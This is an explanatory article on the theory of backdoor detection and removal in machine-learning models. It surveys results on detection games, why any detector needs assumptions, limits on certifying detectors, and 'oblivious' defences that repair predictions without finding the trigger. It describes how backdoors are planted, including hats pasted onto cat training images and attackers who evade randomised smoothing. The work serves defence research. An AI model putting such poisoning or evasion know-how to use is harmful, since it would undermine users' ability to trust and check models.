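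If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest achievable chance of winning is:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

The symbol Θ means that a constant factor is omitted. The number d is the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the class is. Defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

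The defender wins by repeatedly learning a new function from the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then having these functions vote on the suspicious input. If the backdoor changes very few answers, most of the functions are learned only from unchanged answers, and the vote gives the clean answer. Suppose the VC dimension d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, each function would be learned from about 200,000 answers, with at most a 20% chance that any of them had been changed. With enough votes, the defender would lose at most about 1.5% of games. A network with millions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the millions, so the backdoor would have to be far rarer for the same guarantee.

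This method takes too long to run in practice. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also found a very fast defence for decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. It counts the yes-or-no questions the tree asks before reaching an endpoint, where it gives its answer. Only about one random input in a million reaches any particular endpoint that takes 20 questions, so a backdoor that changes the answer for few inputs has to be at a deep endpoint like this. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching one that deep, so flagging inputs that do would rarely cause false alarms.

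No efficient defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. The proof uses an obfuscated function, which Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce, but a dishonest trainer could build one on purpose if obfuscation became practical. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers.

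### Why every detector needs an assumption

Detection is sometimes difficult because it is unclear what counts as a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto correctly labelled cat photographs in ImageNet's training set. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model towards predicting "cat". They also found that adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unaltered data predict "tennis ball". The two models respond to the added object in much the same way, although the first has a planted backdoor and the second an intrinsic one.

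Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, assumes that the trigger is small.

Their own method, which needs the training data, assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes when the training set gains one more example with that feature. If the assumption holds and their estimates are accurate enough, the method provably finds the poisoned examples. The assumption initially failed in one of their eight CIFAR-10 tests, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, because the model had already learned the trigger so well that one more poisoned image made no difference. Measuring strength on smaller random samples of the data fixed the problem.

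Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a related limit. They consider a "universal" detector, which must work for every possible distribution of clean data and almost every possible distribution of poisoned data. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no such detector can guarantee better results than guessing. If there are K possible examples, the training set must contain at least about this many:

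√(β × K × ln(1 / 2α))

Here α is the allowed error rate, averaged over clean and backdoored models, and β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions can overlap. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so K is 256³⁰⁷². With an error rate of 10% and almost no overlap (β = 0.001), the detector would need more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

The limit applies even to a detector that sees all the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly, so a post-training detector can't avoid it. Pichler and colleagues assume that the attacker only poisons the data and that the model is then trained in the ordinary way. An attacker who trains and uploads the model can copy any poisoning attack, so the limit applies to that attacker too.

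However, real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, and a useful detector doesn't have to work on the rest. The theorem's definition of a backdoor includes any sufficiently different replacement data, whether or not the trained model misbehaves. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but doesn't show that a particular detector will fail on road signs. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios.

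### What an evaluator can claim

Adding more attacks to a test can't certify a detector against every attacker who controls training. If one-way functions exist, a theorem rules out such a certificate for any detector that uses only queries. Nobody has proved that certification is impossible for a detector that reads the weights of an ordinary trained network, but catching every attack on a finite list doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch a new one.

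Even so, good results on known attacks are informative. For example, BAN's high detection rate in its designers' comparison is evidence that it would catch an uploader who copied one of those five attacks on a similar network.

A company that hires a contractor to train a model could also supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the contractor ran the agreed training, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. This would block an attacker who tampers only with the randomness. The proof takes considerably more computation to produce than the training itself, and it helps much less if the client relies on the contractor to design the training. This method can't be applied afterwards to a model from a public hub that came without such a proof.

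### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program compute 27 + 60 = 87 and 45 − 60 = 85. The user then has it add 87 and 85, which gives 72, the correct sum. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 27 + 45 wrong.

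Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates from the two answers. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the attacker can't corrupt many of the answers without making the model inaccurate on ordinary data, which the defender can check for. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values.

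There are also methods for polynomial functions and for a class that includes shallow decision trees, though the method for that class also requires some labelled examples of ordinary data. None of the methods requires reading the model's weights or finding the backdoor, so they work even on models whose backdoors no efficient detector could find. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about the correct labels, which the attacker doesn't control, rather than about the trigger.

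Repairing a prediction reduces its accuracy. In the basic linear method, a model with 100 input values must usually be accurate to within 1/2,000 for the repaired prediction to be accurate to within 1. An improved version loses less accuracy if the errors in the true labels are random rather than malicious.

Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of an input, requires weaker assumptions about the data but gives less protection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. An attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can make larger changes. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker targeting a particular input can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The linear method avoids this because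 it spreads its queries over the whole range of ordinary inputs.

Nobody has shown that road-sign labels are close to a simple function of the pixels, so these guarantees don't yet extend to the image classifiers that researchers use to test detectors.
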